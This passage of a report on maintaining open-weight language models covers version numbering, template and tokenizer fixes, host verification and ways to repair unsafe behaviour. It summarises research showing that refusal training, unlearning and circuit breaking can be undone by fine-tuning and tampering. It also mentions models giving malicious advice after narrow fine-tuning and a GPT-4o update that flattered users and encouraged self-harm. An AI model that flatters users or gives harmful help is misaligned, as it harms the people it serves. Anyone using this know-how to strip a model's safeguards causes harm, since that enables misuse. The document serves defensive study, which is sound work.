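| Training infrastructure | 73,438 | 31% |
| Output data | 72,393 | 31% |
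| Project metadata | 64,377 | 27% |

One commit can belong to several types. The labels come from a scheme for software projects, and some fit model repositories badly. For instance, "output data" includes uploading weights in a new format. Changes to user documentation made up a larger share of commits after a long pause, reaching 40% when more than a week had passed since the previous commit.

With either classification, someone looking for a particular fix still has to open the commit and compare the files. This works for a template or a configuration file, but users depend on the publisher to explain changes to weights, and a commit message such as "update pytorch_model.bin" contains no explanation.

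### Code on GitHub and weights on Hugging Face

Many developers keep their training code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and publish only the finished model on Hugging Face. The record of changes is then split between two sites. A developer may correct the training script on GitHub without retraining the model, or correct a description on one site and forget to correct it on the other.

In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) examined 904 model variants and their GitHub repositories. They grouped the variants into 325 families, each sharing one GitHub repository. In one family, an Indonesian version of BERT, the owner created the Hugging Face repository on 23 June 2020 and left it unchanged for three months. During July and August, the GitHub repository received many changes, including updates to the model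 card, corrected model names and a different base model in the code. When the owner resumed work on Hugging Face on 22 September, they copied over only a few of these changes, so some of the information there remained out of date.

The researchers sorted the families into eight patterns according to which site became active first, how much the activity overlapped in time and how intense it was. The most common pattern, "Disperse", accounted for 39.4% and had little overlap and long delays. One site was often inactive while work continued on the other. On average, activity on Hugging Face followed activity on GitHub by 15.82 days.

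That delay does not measure how long a fix takes to reach users, because Ajibode and colleagues compared the dates of commits and did not follow individual changes from one site to the other. Many changes on GitHub tidy the code or make training faster, so they do not need to reach Hugging Face. Two commits on the same day may also be unrelated, and the researchers think the real gap is larger than their figures suggest. The study gives good evidence that work on the two sites is often out of sync, but it does not show how many users ended up with a faulty model as a result.

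One of their proposals, which would help even if nobody synchronised anything, is for publishers to state which commit of the training code produced each set of weights. An outsider who found a bug in the code could then work out which models it might have affected.

### Major, minor and patch for a model

Semantic versioning depends on a shared idea of compatibility. A software library's interface is the set of commands other programs can give it and the form of the results. If a new version accepts the same commands and returns results of the same form and meaning, old programs should continue to work. In their paper on version names, Ajibode and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed what compatibility means for a language model. They ask whether a new base model, further training on new data or a new licence should count as a major change, a minor one or a patch.

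A publisher could apply the scheme to the form of a model's input and output:

| Number | Possible meaning for a model |
|---|---|
| Major | A new tokenizer, chat format or architecture, so users have to change their software |
| Minor | New weights that work with the same software |
| Patch | A corrected template, setting or model card, with the same weights |

Under the scheme in the table, an engineer could tell whether the new files will load, but not whether the model still does its job. Suppose a shop uses a model to sort emails, and its software expects the one-word answer "refund" or "complaint". After an update, the model answers "This is a refund request." This would count as a minor update, because the model still takes in text and returns text and its configuration files are unchanged, but the shop's software would no longer recognise the answers.

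Ajibode and colleagues would generally treat further training on new data as a minor change, and they criticise owners who give such models a new major version number. GLM-5.3 is an awkward case for that view because further training alone more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, the test of working attacks. Its name suggests a small step from GLM-5.2, so a hosting company that approved minor updates automatically would have accepted a much more dangerous model.

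Another approach is to define compatibility by behaviour. The publisher would choose a set of tests, run them on every new version and raise the major number whenever a result changed by more than a stated amount. Ajibode and colleagues suggest a similar approach, using a tool to propose a version number based on changes in performance, configuration, architecture, training data and the software the model needs. Defining compatibility by behaviour would make version numbers more consistent, but only for the tasks in the tests. Users also want different things from an update. If a model starts refusing more medical questions, the operator of a children's website may welcome the change as a safety fix, but it breaks the product for a clinic.

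A single version number can't convey everything users need to know. Ajibode and colleagues favour storing details such as the base model, size and training method in separate fields outside the name. Publishers could add the results of their behaviour tests. Users would have to read more than a version number, but they could check the parts that matter to their application.

### A firmer rule in serving software

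The usual rule works much better for the programs that run models, which have an ordinary software interface. On 13 November 2026, Hugging Face's llama.cpp team released version 1.0.0 of llama.cpp, which runs language models on anything from home computers to company servers. It also released version 1.0.0 of ggml, the library that does the underlying mathematics. By the time of the announcement, ggml-org's *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026), the project was three and a half years old and many applications depended on the two libraries.

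According to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026), the team promised to raise the major version number of either library whenever an update makes its interface incompatible. The promise covers both the commands that programmers write in their source code and the way already compiled programs connect to the library. A change to that connection can crash an application even though its source code is still correct.

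ggml 1.0.0 itself contains changes of this kind. In the notes to ggml-org's *Release v1.0.0*, the developers record that they removed old public commands that they had already marked for removal. An application that still uses one of these has to change before it can move to the new version. Its maintainer can look up the missing command, and a compiler will usually find every place where the program calls it. No comparable tool can search an application for every place that relies on a habit of the old weights.

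The promise does not cover the answers a model gives. llama.cpp supports more than 150 variants of model architecture, and an update could correct how it handles one of them without changing any command. A faster method of calculation can also round numbers differently, which occasionally changes the next word a model produces. In both cases, users could see different output while the major version number stayed the same. Someone who wants to repeat a test therefore has to record the version and settings of the serving software as well as the commit of the model's repository.

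## Fixing templates, tokenizers and serving software

Many of the faults that users find in the first weeks after a release are in the chat template, the tokenizer's settings or the serving software (the program that loads the weights and answers requests), rather than in the weights. The publisher has usually tested the model with its own software, but users run it with many other programs, which may format messages differently or fail to recognise where an answer ends. These faults are much quicker to fix than faults in the weights, so it makes sense to rule them out before retraining.

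### From a message to the end of an answer

Suppose someone asks a chat application for the capital of France. The chat template puts a marker before the question to show that a user is speaking, and another after it to close the message. It then adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the model writes a reply instead of continuing the user's text. The tokenizer turns the result into numbers. Each marker is a "special token" with its own number.

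The model uses these numbers to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. The serving software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model learned in training to end a reply with a particular token, and the serving software stops when that token appears. Forgather's *eos and generate stopping*, a guide to how this works in Hugging Face's Transformers library, explains that the library takes its stop tokens from the settings file for text generation. The tokenizer's settings also name an end token, but the library does not use it to decide when to stop. Many chat models need more than one stop token. Llama 3 lists three and Qwen 3 lists two.

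Many models were trained on texts that each began with a single start token. If both the template and the tokenizer add one, the prompt begins with two. In *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* (2024), Daniel Han of Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, called this a very common mistake among people fine-tuning Llama 3. A model trained with two start tokens loses accuracy when it later receives only one. Nothing crashes, so its owner may never find out why. llama.cpp now prints a warning when a prompt begins with two start tokens.

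A wrong end token affects everyone who uses the model. If the list of stop tokens doesn't include the one the model produces, the user may see a stray marker after a good answer. In worse cases the model keeps going, making up another question and answering it, until it reaches the length limit.

A wrong padding token harms only people who train the model further. Training software handles several examples at once and fills out the shorter ones with a padding token, which it ignores when it calculates the model's errors. If the same token also marks the end of each example, the software may ignore the real endings too, and then the fine-tuned model never learns to stop. AI Engineer (2024), in notes on Han's talk, adds that this depends on how the software identifies padding. A program that records which positions it filled, instead of looking for the token's number, avoids the problem.

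### Phi-4

Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, had the wrong end and padding tokens, as Daniel and Michael Han described in Unsloth's *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* on 10 January 2025. The tokenizer's settings used the end-of-text token as the start, end and padding token. According to the Hans, the end token should have been the end-of-message token, and the padding token should have been one the model did not use for anything else. The template also opened an assistant turn every time, even when the serving software had not requested one.

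In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Willison confirmed that he had seen one symptom, odd markers at the end of Phi-4's answers, a few days earlier and now knew the cause.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Windows Report's *Microsoft's latest Phi-4 is plagued by at least 4 bugs* gives Unsloth's estimate that the faults reduced accuracy by about 5% to 10%. Unsloth's post cites a public leaderboard on which its version scored at least as well as Microsoft's, one user's private multiple-choice test, and a drawing of a house made of text characters. Unsloth had also converted the model to the architecture of Meta's Llama, so the leaderboard comparison does not isolate the effect of the fixes.

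Microsoft ran extra tests before merging the changes. In *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, a Microsoft engineer with the username gugarosa said the tests were to make sure that the model lost no abilities. One user asked whether the better scores Unsloth reported would reveal answers that stopped too early or became incoherent. gugarosa replied that Microsoft was checking for such problems, which was one reason for the delay. Fine-tuning had used the end-of-message token, but some of the earlier training had used the end-of-text token. *Request to fix bugs quicker next time* complained that the merge had taken almost a month, and that many people would probably never replace their faulty copies.

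The correction introduced a new fault. The first version of Microsoft's *generation_config.json*, the settings file for text generation, listed both tokens as stop tokens, but the version Microsoft merged listed only the end-of-message token. In *Intermittent nonsensical output*, ben-ubi then asked the updated model for the capital of France, using vLLM, a popular serving program. The model answered correctly, but then started a new user turn and wrote a physics exercise in Hindi. Putting both tokens back on the list seemed to fix the problem.

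gugarosa later published the explanation on Hugging Face. After the sentence "The capital of France is Paris.", the model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 72% and the end-of-message token 27%. Software that always picks the likelier token therefore picks the one that no longer ends the answer. The Hans had been right that the tokenizer's settings lacked the end-of-message token, but Phi-4 needs both. gugarosa proposed restoring the old list and reproduced the fault with vLLM 0.24.0. ben-ubi had reported it with version 0.7.2, so it had survived many releases of the serving program.

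Developers keep making the padding mistake. Han had already pointed it out in Phi-3, and Unsloth found it again in Phi-4-mini.

### Gemma 4

Google's template for Gemma 4 had faults that mostly appeared when the model worked as an agent. An agent makes a series of tool calls, which are structured requests to run an outside function such as a web search. After each call, the application sends the whole conversation through the template again, so small formatting errors can accumulate. *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request* describes a loop in which the template writes an old tool call back in the wrong format, the model repeats the error, the software cannot read the new call, and the retry adds another bad example to the conversation.

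In July 2026 Google corrected the template. Its list of changes on Hugging Face includes four repairs:

- Empty values now appear as "null", where the old template wrote "None", a word from the Python programming language.
- If an application supplies a tool call's details in the wrong form, the template now reports an error. Before, it silently produced a malformed call.
- The template keeps the model's reasoning from earlier steps in a chain of tool calls.
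- When two assistant messages follow each other, every marker that opens a turn now has one that closes it.

The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs* gives Google's results for the 31-billion-weight model. After the update, the model's score rose by 10.1 points to 62.7% on a simulated telecoms help desk and by 4.5 points to 25.8% on TerminalBench 2, which tests command-line work. On BFCL, a collection of function-calling tasks, it rose by only 0.4 points. The update also included other changes, so the template may not account for all the gains. Google kept the name "Gemma 4", and users objected that the updated model should have been called "Gemma 4.1".

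Google's decision to keep earlier reasoning conflicts with an automated report that another developer posted on Hugging Face. In tests on a cut-down derivative of Gemma 4, the model fell into repetitive loops in 4 of 12 runs when the template returned its earlier reasoning, and in none when it did not. If returning the reasoning had no effect, a difference this large would still occur about one time in eleven. The right choice also depends on how the developer trained the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the company trained the model on conversations that included its past reasoning, and that the template must return all of that reasoning, whereas Z.ai recommends dropping past reasoning from GLM-5.3's chats.

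### The commentary channel in gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI's gpt-oss models label each part of their output with a channel. Reasoning goes into one channel, the final answer into another, and tool calls into one named "commentary". The template lists the permitted channels at the start of every prompt. A user reported on Hugging Face that the gpt-oss-20b template lists "commentary" even when the application supplies no tools, and proposed removing it in that case.

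The user tested the change on BFCL in a mode that leaves the request's tools field empty. The prompt describes the available functions in ordinary text, and the model has to write its call as text too.

| Test | What the model should do | Original template | Changed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| live_simple | Make one correct call | 3.1% | 36.7% |
| simple_python | Make one correct call to a Python function | 1.8% | 36.6% |
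| multi_turn_base | Complete a task over several turns | 0.2% | 14.6% |
| live_relevance | Make a call when a function fits | 3.1% | 41.4% |
| irrelevance | Make no call when no function fits | 99.9% | 93.8% |

The reporter considers the fall in the last row harmless, reasoning that the model now tries to answer where it used to fail silently and that the test counts those attempts as errors.

This is partly right. A model that never produces a readable call gets full marks on the irrelevance test, so the original 99.9% mostly reflects how rarely the model called anything. But an answer in plain words would also pass. The model fails only if it calls a function that does not fit, which in a real application could mean sending an unwanted email. It made such calls in about 6% of these tasks after the change, compared with 0.1% before.

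Most applications would still gain from the changed template. It gives more correct results whenever more than about 15% of requests need a tool call, assuming that an unwanted call is as bad as a missed one, and that live_simple is typical of requests that need a call and irrelevance of those that don't. An application whose tools can delete files or spend money would need a higher share of requests that need a call to benefit, or a check before each call.

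The reporter also writes that the fault breaks "nearly every non-tool-call task", but the figures cannot support this because all the tests involve calling functions, not ordinary conversation. The low scores that remain suggest that the model is weak in this mode or that something else in the set-up is wrong.

Another user objected that the change would waste computing. Serving software stores its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them if the next prompt begins the same way. If an application added a tool halfway through a conversation, the list of channels at the start would change and the software would have to process everything again. The user then largely withdrew the objection because the original template already adds a line about tools near the start when an application supplies them, so the stored calculations would be lost anyway.

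The discussion shows no reply from OpenAI and no sign that it adopted the change. The company does accept outside fixes of this kind. For the larger gpt-oss-120b, dkundel-openai and Cuenca added the token that ends a tool call to the list of stop tokens, a change that came from a Hugging Face employee.

### The same weights on different hosts

Hosting companies can differ in their templates, settings and compression even when they start from the same weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how large the effect can be. Its author ran Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM 0.11.0 and sent it the 4,000 requests that Moonshot uses to check hosting companies. The model made 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service.

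The largest fault left the marker that opens the assistant's turn out of Kimi's prompts. Kimi's template adds this marker only when the serving software sets an option, but the tokenizer's code did not list that option by name. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that the code lists by name, so it dropped this one. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model often just continued the text. Phi-4's template had the opposite fault and added the marker even when the software had not set the option.

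vLLM also converted empty messages into a list with one empty item, and Kimi's template copied that list, brackets included, into the prompt. The remaining fault involved the labels that identify tool calls. Kimi's labels have the form "functions.search:2", but some of the test conversations contained shorter ones such as "search:0". The model imitated them, and vLLM then threw away calls that were otherwise valid. Moonshot's own service avoids this by renaming old labels before the model receives them, a step that someone who downloads the weights would not know about.

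Moonshot corrected the template and the tokenizer's settings, and the author proposed changes to vLLM. In the next test, the model made 1,007 valid calls, although the text of the post gives 971. Another 318 calls failed the format check, some because the model had called a tool that was not in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the model to the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

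### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot published the test so that customers could choose a host on more than price and speed. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares a host's response to each of the 4,000 requests with the response of Moonshot's own service. Its main measure is whether the two call a tool on the same requests. This is an F1 score, which here comes to:

F1 = 2 × B ÷ (H + M)

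B is the number of requests on which both the host and Moonshot call a tool, H is the total on which the host does, and M is the total on which Moonshot does. Complete agreement gives 100%. Moonshot also tested its own service several times to see how much the score varies by chance. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the score averaged 76%, with a low of 75.81%, and Moonshot set the pass mark at 73%. For K2-0905, the September 2025 version of K2, the score averaged 84%, with a low of 82.71%, and the pass mark was 80%.

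The verifier also reports the share of a host's tool calls that have the required format, but this measure has no pass mark. The results below are from the verifier's latest comparison of named companies, dated 15 November 2025.

| Model | Host | Agreement on when to call a tool | Calls in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | Fireworks | 73% or more | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Together | 73% or more | 84.63% |
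| K2 Thinking | NovitaAI | 72.22% | 96.46% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 68.10% | 83.05% |
| K2-0905 | Fireworks | 80% or more | 100% |
| K2-0905 | Together | 80% or more | 71.96% |
| K2-0905 | Groq | 69.52% | 100% |
| K2-0905 | Nebius | 50.60% | 84.47% |

Eleven of the 13 outside deployments of K2 Thinking passed, as did 12 of the 14 outside deployments of K2-0905. These totals include test runs of two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang.

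A pass is weaker evidence than it looks. Together passed for K2-0905 even though more than a quarter of its tool calls had the wrong format. The pass mark for K2 Thinking is also low. Moonshot's service called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests, so a host that called one on every request would score about 66%, only seven points below the mark. Chutes nearly did this, calling a tool on 3,657 requests. NovitaAI, however, missed the mark by less than a point and might pass if tested again.

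The verifier does not check whether a call makes sense. A host whose model looks up the weather in the wrong city can still get full marks. Because Moonshot's service is the standard, a fault it shares with a host counts as agreement. Half of the requests are public, so a host could tune its system to them, and it could also change its settings after the test. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it has an interest in rivals scoring poorly.

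Moonshot expanded the test when it released Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that many of the odd scores users had reported came from incorrect settings, such as the wrong temperature. The new version first checks that a host enforces the correct settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* adapts this step and tests five settings. To pass, a host must accept every default value and reject every altered one.

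Five further checks cover reading text in images, answering questions about images, long mathematics problems, tool calls and programming. The mathematics problems are included because long answers reveal damage from compression that short ones do not. The whole series took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which is too much for most customers. None of the checks measures whether a host's version still refuses harmful requests.

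Moonshot has promised a public ranking of hosts and gives them early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do. The K2.6 model card directs hosts to the verifier, but the deployment section of the card for its 2026 successor, Kimi K3, does not mention the verifier.

### Testing a repair

The easiest way to test a new template is to pass sample conversations, including some with empty messages and several tool calls, through the old and new templates and compare the resulting text, which doesn't require running the model. The report on Gemma's loops includes a similar one-minute test, which puts a made-up word in the model's earlier reasoning and checks whether it appears in the next prompt. For faults that are hard to see in the text, the vLLM post recommends comparing the token numbers that the model receives.

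These comparisons show what a repair changes, but testing whether it helps requires running the model. Georgi Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp, noted on Hugging Face that Gemma 4's template added a line break after the model's reasoning that the model had not written. Each prompt therefore differed from the stored text, so llama.cpp had to process long passages again. Gerganov proposed deleting the line break. Luciano Martins, who had worked on Google's new template, replied that he had tried this and that scores on tests combining tool calls with reasoning had fallen by 7% or more.

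Gerganov then showed that Gemma left out the line break on llama.cpp, whereas Qwen3.6 wrote one, and suggested checking whether llama.cpp or something else was responsible. The one-character change looked obviously right but would have made the model worse, which Google knew only because it had run the tests.

Phi-4 shows that such tests also have to cover how answers end, because a multiple-choice test may not reveal that a model keeps writing after a correct answer. gugarosa later gave the model a short question, always took the most likely token, and compared the output from two versions of Transformers and two of vLLM. Running this check before the merge would have caught the fault.

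### Compressed copies

Many people who run models at home use a compressed copy in the GGUF format, which llama.cpp reads. A GGUF file contains the weights, tokenizer, stop tokens and chat template. When the publisher corrects the template in its own repository, existing GGUF files do not change, so the maker of those files has to put the new template into each one and upload it again.

A small tool can rewrite the template inside an existing file, so the maker does not have to compress the weights again. Users with the technical skill can do the same to their own copies. Everyone else has to download the whole file again, often many gigabytes, to get a few lines of new text. *Critical Unsloth Gemma-4 Chat Template Updates for Tool Calling* advised Gemma users to do this. Daniel Han, posting as danielhanchen (2026), added Google's corrected template to a compressed copy of the 31-billion-weight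 Gemma 4 on 18 July. The 12-billion-weight copy followed six days later.

A program may not use the template in a corrected file. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user of Ollama, a program for running models at home, reports that a compressed Gemma 4 file contained the full template but that Hugging Face supplied Ollama with a much shorter one. To be sure that a repair has taken effect, a user has to check the prompt that their own program sends to the model.

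## Replacing the weights to correct behaviour

If a model still misbehaves with the right template, tokenizer and serving software, the fault is probably in what it has learned, and the publisher has to change the weights.

### Why a learned fault has no small patch

Suppose a model sometimes puts Chinese words into its English answers. The weights that cause this are also used for grammar, translation and much else, and no file in the release contains an instruction that someone could delete to stop it.

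To correct the habit, the developer collects examples of good answers and trains the model on them. After each small batch, the training program calculates how to change each weight slightly to bring the model's output closer to the examples, then makes those changes. Each adjustment of the weights is called a step, and a round of fine-tuning may take hundreds or thousands. The calculation does not account for abilities that the examples do not cover, so the developer usually mixes in examples of what the model should keep doing, and then has to test the new checkpoint to see what has got worse.

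Training can have side effects on a model's behaviour in unrelated subjects. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that gave malicious advice on entirely different topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code.

Researchers have also tried to change single beliefs by editing selected weights. Casper and colleagues note that such edits often fail to carry over to related questions and can disturb other beliefs. For example, a model edited to give a new name for a company's director may still give the old name when asked who signed the annual report.

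### Replacement checkpoints and their scores

DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team published three replacements in 2025 with scores for the old and new versions. The table shows some of the largest gains, together with tests on which the new version did worse.

| New version | Test | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 70.0 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.1 | 27.8 |
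| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Web research (BrowseComp) | 30.0 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Web research in Chinese (BrowseComp-zh) | 49.2 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 2091 | 2046 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 24.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | Code editing (Aider-Polyglot) | 59.6 | 57.3 |

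R1-0528 replaced the first version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 in May 2025. In its release note, DeepSeek promised "reduced hallucinations", meaning fewer invented facts, but gave no figure. According to NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, the improvements came from more computing and changes to post-training. R1-0528 scored lower than the first version on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. This does not disprove DeepSeek's claim, because a model can know slightly fewer facts and still invent less when it summarises a document. But users who complained of wrong answers to factual questions have no reason here to expect better ones. The new version also costs more to run. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1 0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* reports that it used an average of 23,000 tokens on each AIME question, compared with 12,000 before.

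DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus after a more specific complaint, that the model's answers mixed Chinese and English and contained random characters. DeepSeek (2025) announced in September that both problems had become rarer. The model card compares the two versions on twelve tests, and the new version did better on nine and worse on three. None of the tests measures mixed language, so the card doesn't show how well the correction worked. DeepSeek also changed the template and tools that the model uses for web research, so the new weights may not be the only cause of the higher score on BrowseComp or the lower score on its Chinese counterpart.

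One group of weights in the new checkpoint, Terminus, did not follow the intended number format, and DeepSeek left the correction to "future model releases". The old V3.1 stayed in its own repository, and the Terminus card refers users to that repository for the general chat template.

Users of the original Qwen3 could switch between a mode that reasoned at length and one that answered directly. ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507* reports that Alibaba dropped this design in July 2025 after discussions with users, and decided to train a separate model for each mode to get the best quality from both. Qwen's model card shows large gains over the old model's direct mode on most tests and a small loss on Aider-Polyglot, which may be chance. The new model cannot reason at length, so an application that used one copy for both purposes now needs two models, each with 235 billion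 weights. Qwen published the new weights in a separate repository instead of overwriting the old ones.

Each replacement bundled several changes. A company that wanted only the language correction in Terminus also had to accept the change in its performance on Chinese web research. The cards also leave out tests that matter for safety. Neither DeepSeek's table for Terminus nor Qwen's shows whether the new version refuses harmful requests more or less often than the old one. Qwen's table has an "Alignment" heading, but it covers following instructions, writing and user preference.

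DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026 as previews that it already planned to replace. DW explained this as a way to use real-world feedback before finalising the models. The official version of the smaller model, V4-Flash-0731, followed at the end of July. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that a new round of fine-tuning, with no change to the architecture, raised the model's scores on independent tests above those of the much larger V4-Pro preview. DeepSeek updated V4-Pro in August, and the new weights take up 893 gigabytes. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, noted that people could still download the April weights.

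### Four ways to repair unsafe behaviour

A publisher may instead learn that its model gives dangerous help, for instance with a biological weapon. The most common remedy is to train the model to refuse such requests. This is fairly quick and cheap, but the model keeps the knowledge. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues in a study described below, compared the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A little further training can bring those abilities back.

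A second remedy, unlearning, is meant to remove the knowledge itself after training. In one version, circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that dangerous subjects no longer produce their previous internal signals, while signals for harmless subjects stay the same. This works well as long as nobody changes the weights, but Bengio and colleagues' November 2025 update cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse unlearning.

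Casper and colleagues put the limit somewhat higher. Inventors often report that their new defences withstand thousands of training examples or more, but in other researchers' tests the best last only several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The two figures come from different tests and don't contradict each other, since training can repeat the same 100 examples many times.

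The publisher can also leave the model unchanged and release a separate filter, a second and usually smaller model that checks requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. This avoids the regressions that come with new weights, and the publisher can update the filter independently. A hosting company or a school that wants the protection can run both models, but the filter can't prevent deliberate misuse because anyone can run the main model without it.

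The remaining option is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This cannot repair an existing model, and training a new one from scratch costs far more than fine-tuning, so in practice developers have to wait until their next model to do it. But the protection may last longer once the weights are public.

### Deep Ignorance

The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, each with the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights. The models differed in whether the researchers had first removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

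The filter has up to two stages. A program first searches for listed terms such as "pathogen" and passes every document that contains fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92% of the documents for the main part of training. A small language model trained on expert-labelled examples can then classify the remaining documents as ones to keep or remove. The two-stage process used less than 1% of the computing that went into training.

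The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main part of training, they removed every document that the word list caught, 8.42% of the total, from both filtered models' data. The two models differed in a shorter final phase on selected, higher-quality text. In that phase, the strong filter again removed every document the list caught (9.36%), while the weak filter used the second stage to keep harmless documents and so removed only 4.96%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

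O'Brien and colleagues measured the result without testing real weapons knowledge by using WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

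The filtered models did no better than chance on that harder version. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, as intended, although circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly more than filtering did. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The difference became much larger when the researchers trained the models further on biology text to see how quickly the knowledge would return. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking but had no such effect on the filtered models. This matters to a company that wants to adapt a model to its own documents without weakening its safeguards.

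The protection has several limits.

- **Supplied information.** When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together.
- **Harmful tendencies.** Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. It does much less against insults or a general willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text.
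- **Scale and realism.** The models were small, handled only text and had no chat training. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once they reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, not far above what picking the longest answer achieves. A model that learns more from less text might make better use of whatever a filter misses.
- **Strength of the attacks.** The tests set only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, and a different attack might work better.

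The researchers also tried teaching a model false biology. This gave no clear advantage over filtering alone and often raised the model's score on the dangerous subjects, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped it guess.

Running ten thousand training steps may not be much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands, and their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. Nobody has measured how much the difficulty of getting data would slow an attacker.

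OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data showed no clear effect on biology scores, which is a reason for caution about filtering. OpenAI had reduced several biology datasets by about half, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed everything that matched their word list. That difference might explain the results, but so might the much larger size of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering may depend on how developers do it, and complain that model cards rarely give enough detail for a comparison.

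### Later tests of durability

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This way, a biology textbook can stay in the data without its one dangerous passage. They found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to about 7 billion weights. They warn that the trend could reverse, since a very large model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They recommend combining filtering with refusal training.

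Cybersecurity knowledge may be harder to filter than biology knowledge, because developers want models to find software flaws so that people can repair them, and much of the same knowledge helps attackers. Casper and colleagues regard filtering such closely linked abilities as an open question. Another difficulty is that GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew during post-training, after the stage at which these filters work.

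Safeguards that rely on refusal did badly in the broadest recent comparison. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Five were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added special defences. A program scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. After the most effective tampering, every model scored above 0.74 and lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

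These are worst cases, since Hossain and colleagues tried many settings for each attack and kept the most harmful result. A less careful attacker might achieve less. The score doesn't measure whether someone could cause harm with the answers. Still, a publisher cannot count on any of these refusal safeguards to survive a determined user. The comparison did not focus on models that had never learned the dangerous material, so it doesn't show how long the effects of data filtering last.

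*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) re-examines the Deep Ignorance models and challenges the filtering evidence. A model's weights can be rewritten in a mathematically equivalent form that gives identical outputs but responds differently to further training. After one such rewriting, the unfiltered model learned the biology more slowly than the strongly filtered one, although its training data and outputs had not changed.

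How quickly a model relearns something therefore depends partly on the form of its weights, not only on what its developer removed. This weakens the claim that filtering alone caused all of the difference in durability, but it does not overturn the finding that the filtered models could not answer the questions when they were released.

*DETER* (November 2026) combines filtering with unlearning. During the first and longest stage of training, it keeps dangerous text out of the ordinary training data but uses that text at intervals to make the model harder to train on the subject later. The approach builds on evidence that early measures last longer. Rathi and Radford, for example, found that filtering worked less well when it began partway through training.

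Developers have already used some of these techniques in public releases, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their effect against real attackers is uncertain because the tests are still unreliable.

### Who benefits from a safety fix

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version, which removed the faulty one for all users. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not have recalled.

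If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, new weights would still have helped many people. Most users who receive harmful advice from a model did not seek it, and a company running a counselling service has good reason to install the correction. If the company fine-tunes the corrected model on its own records, it should repeat the safety tests, because even training on harmless data can weaken a safeguard.

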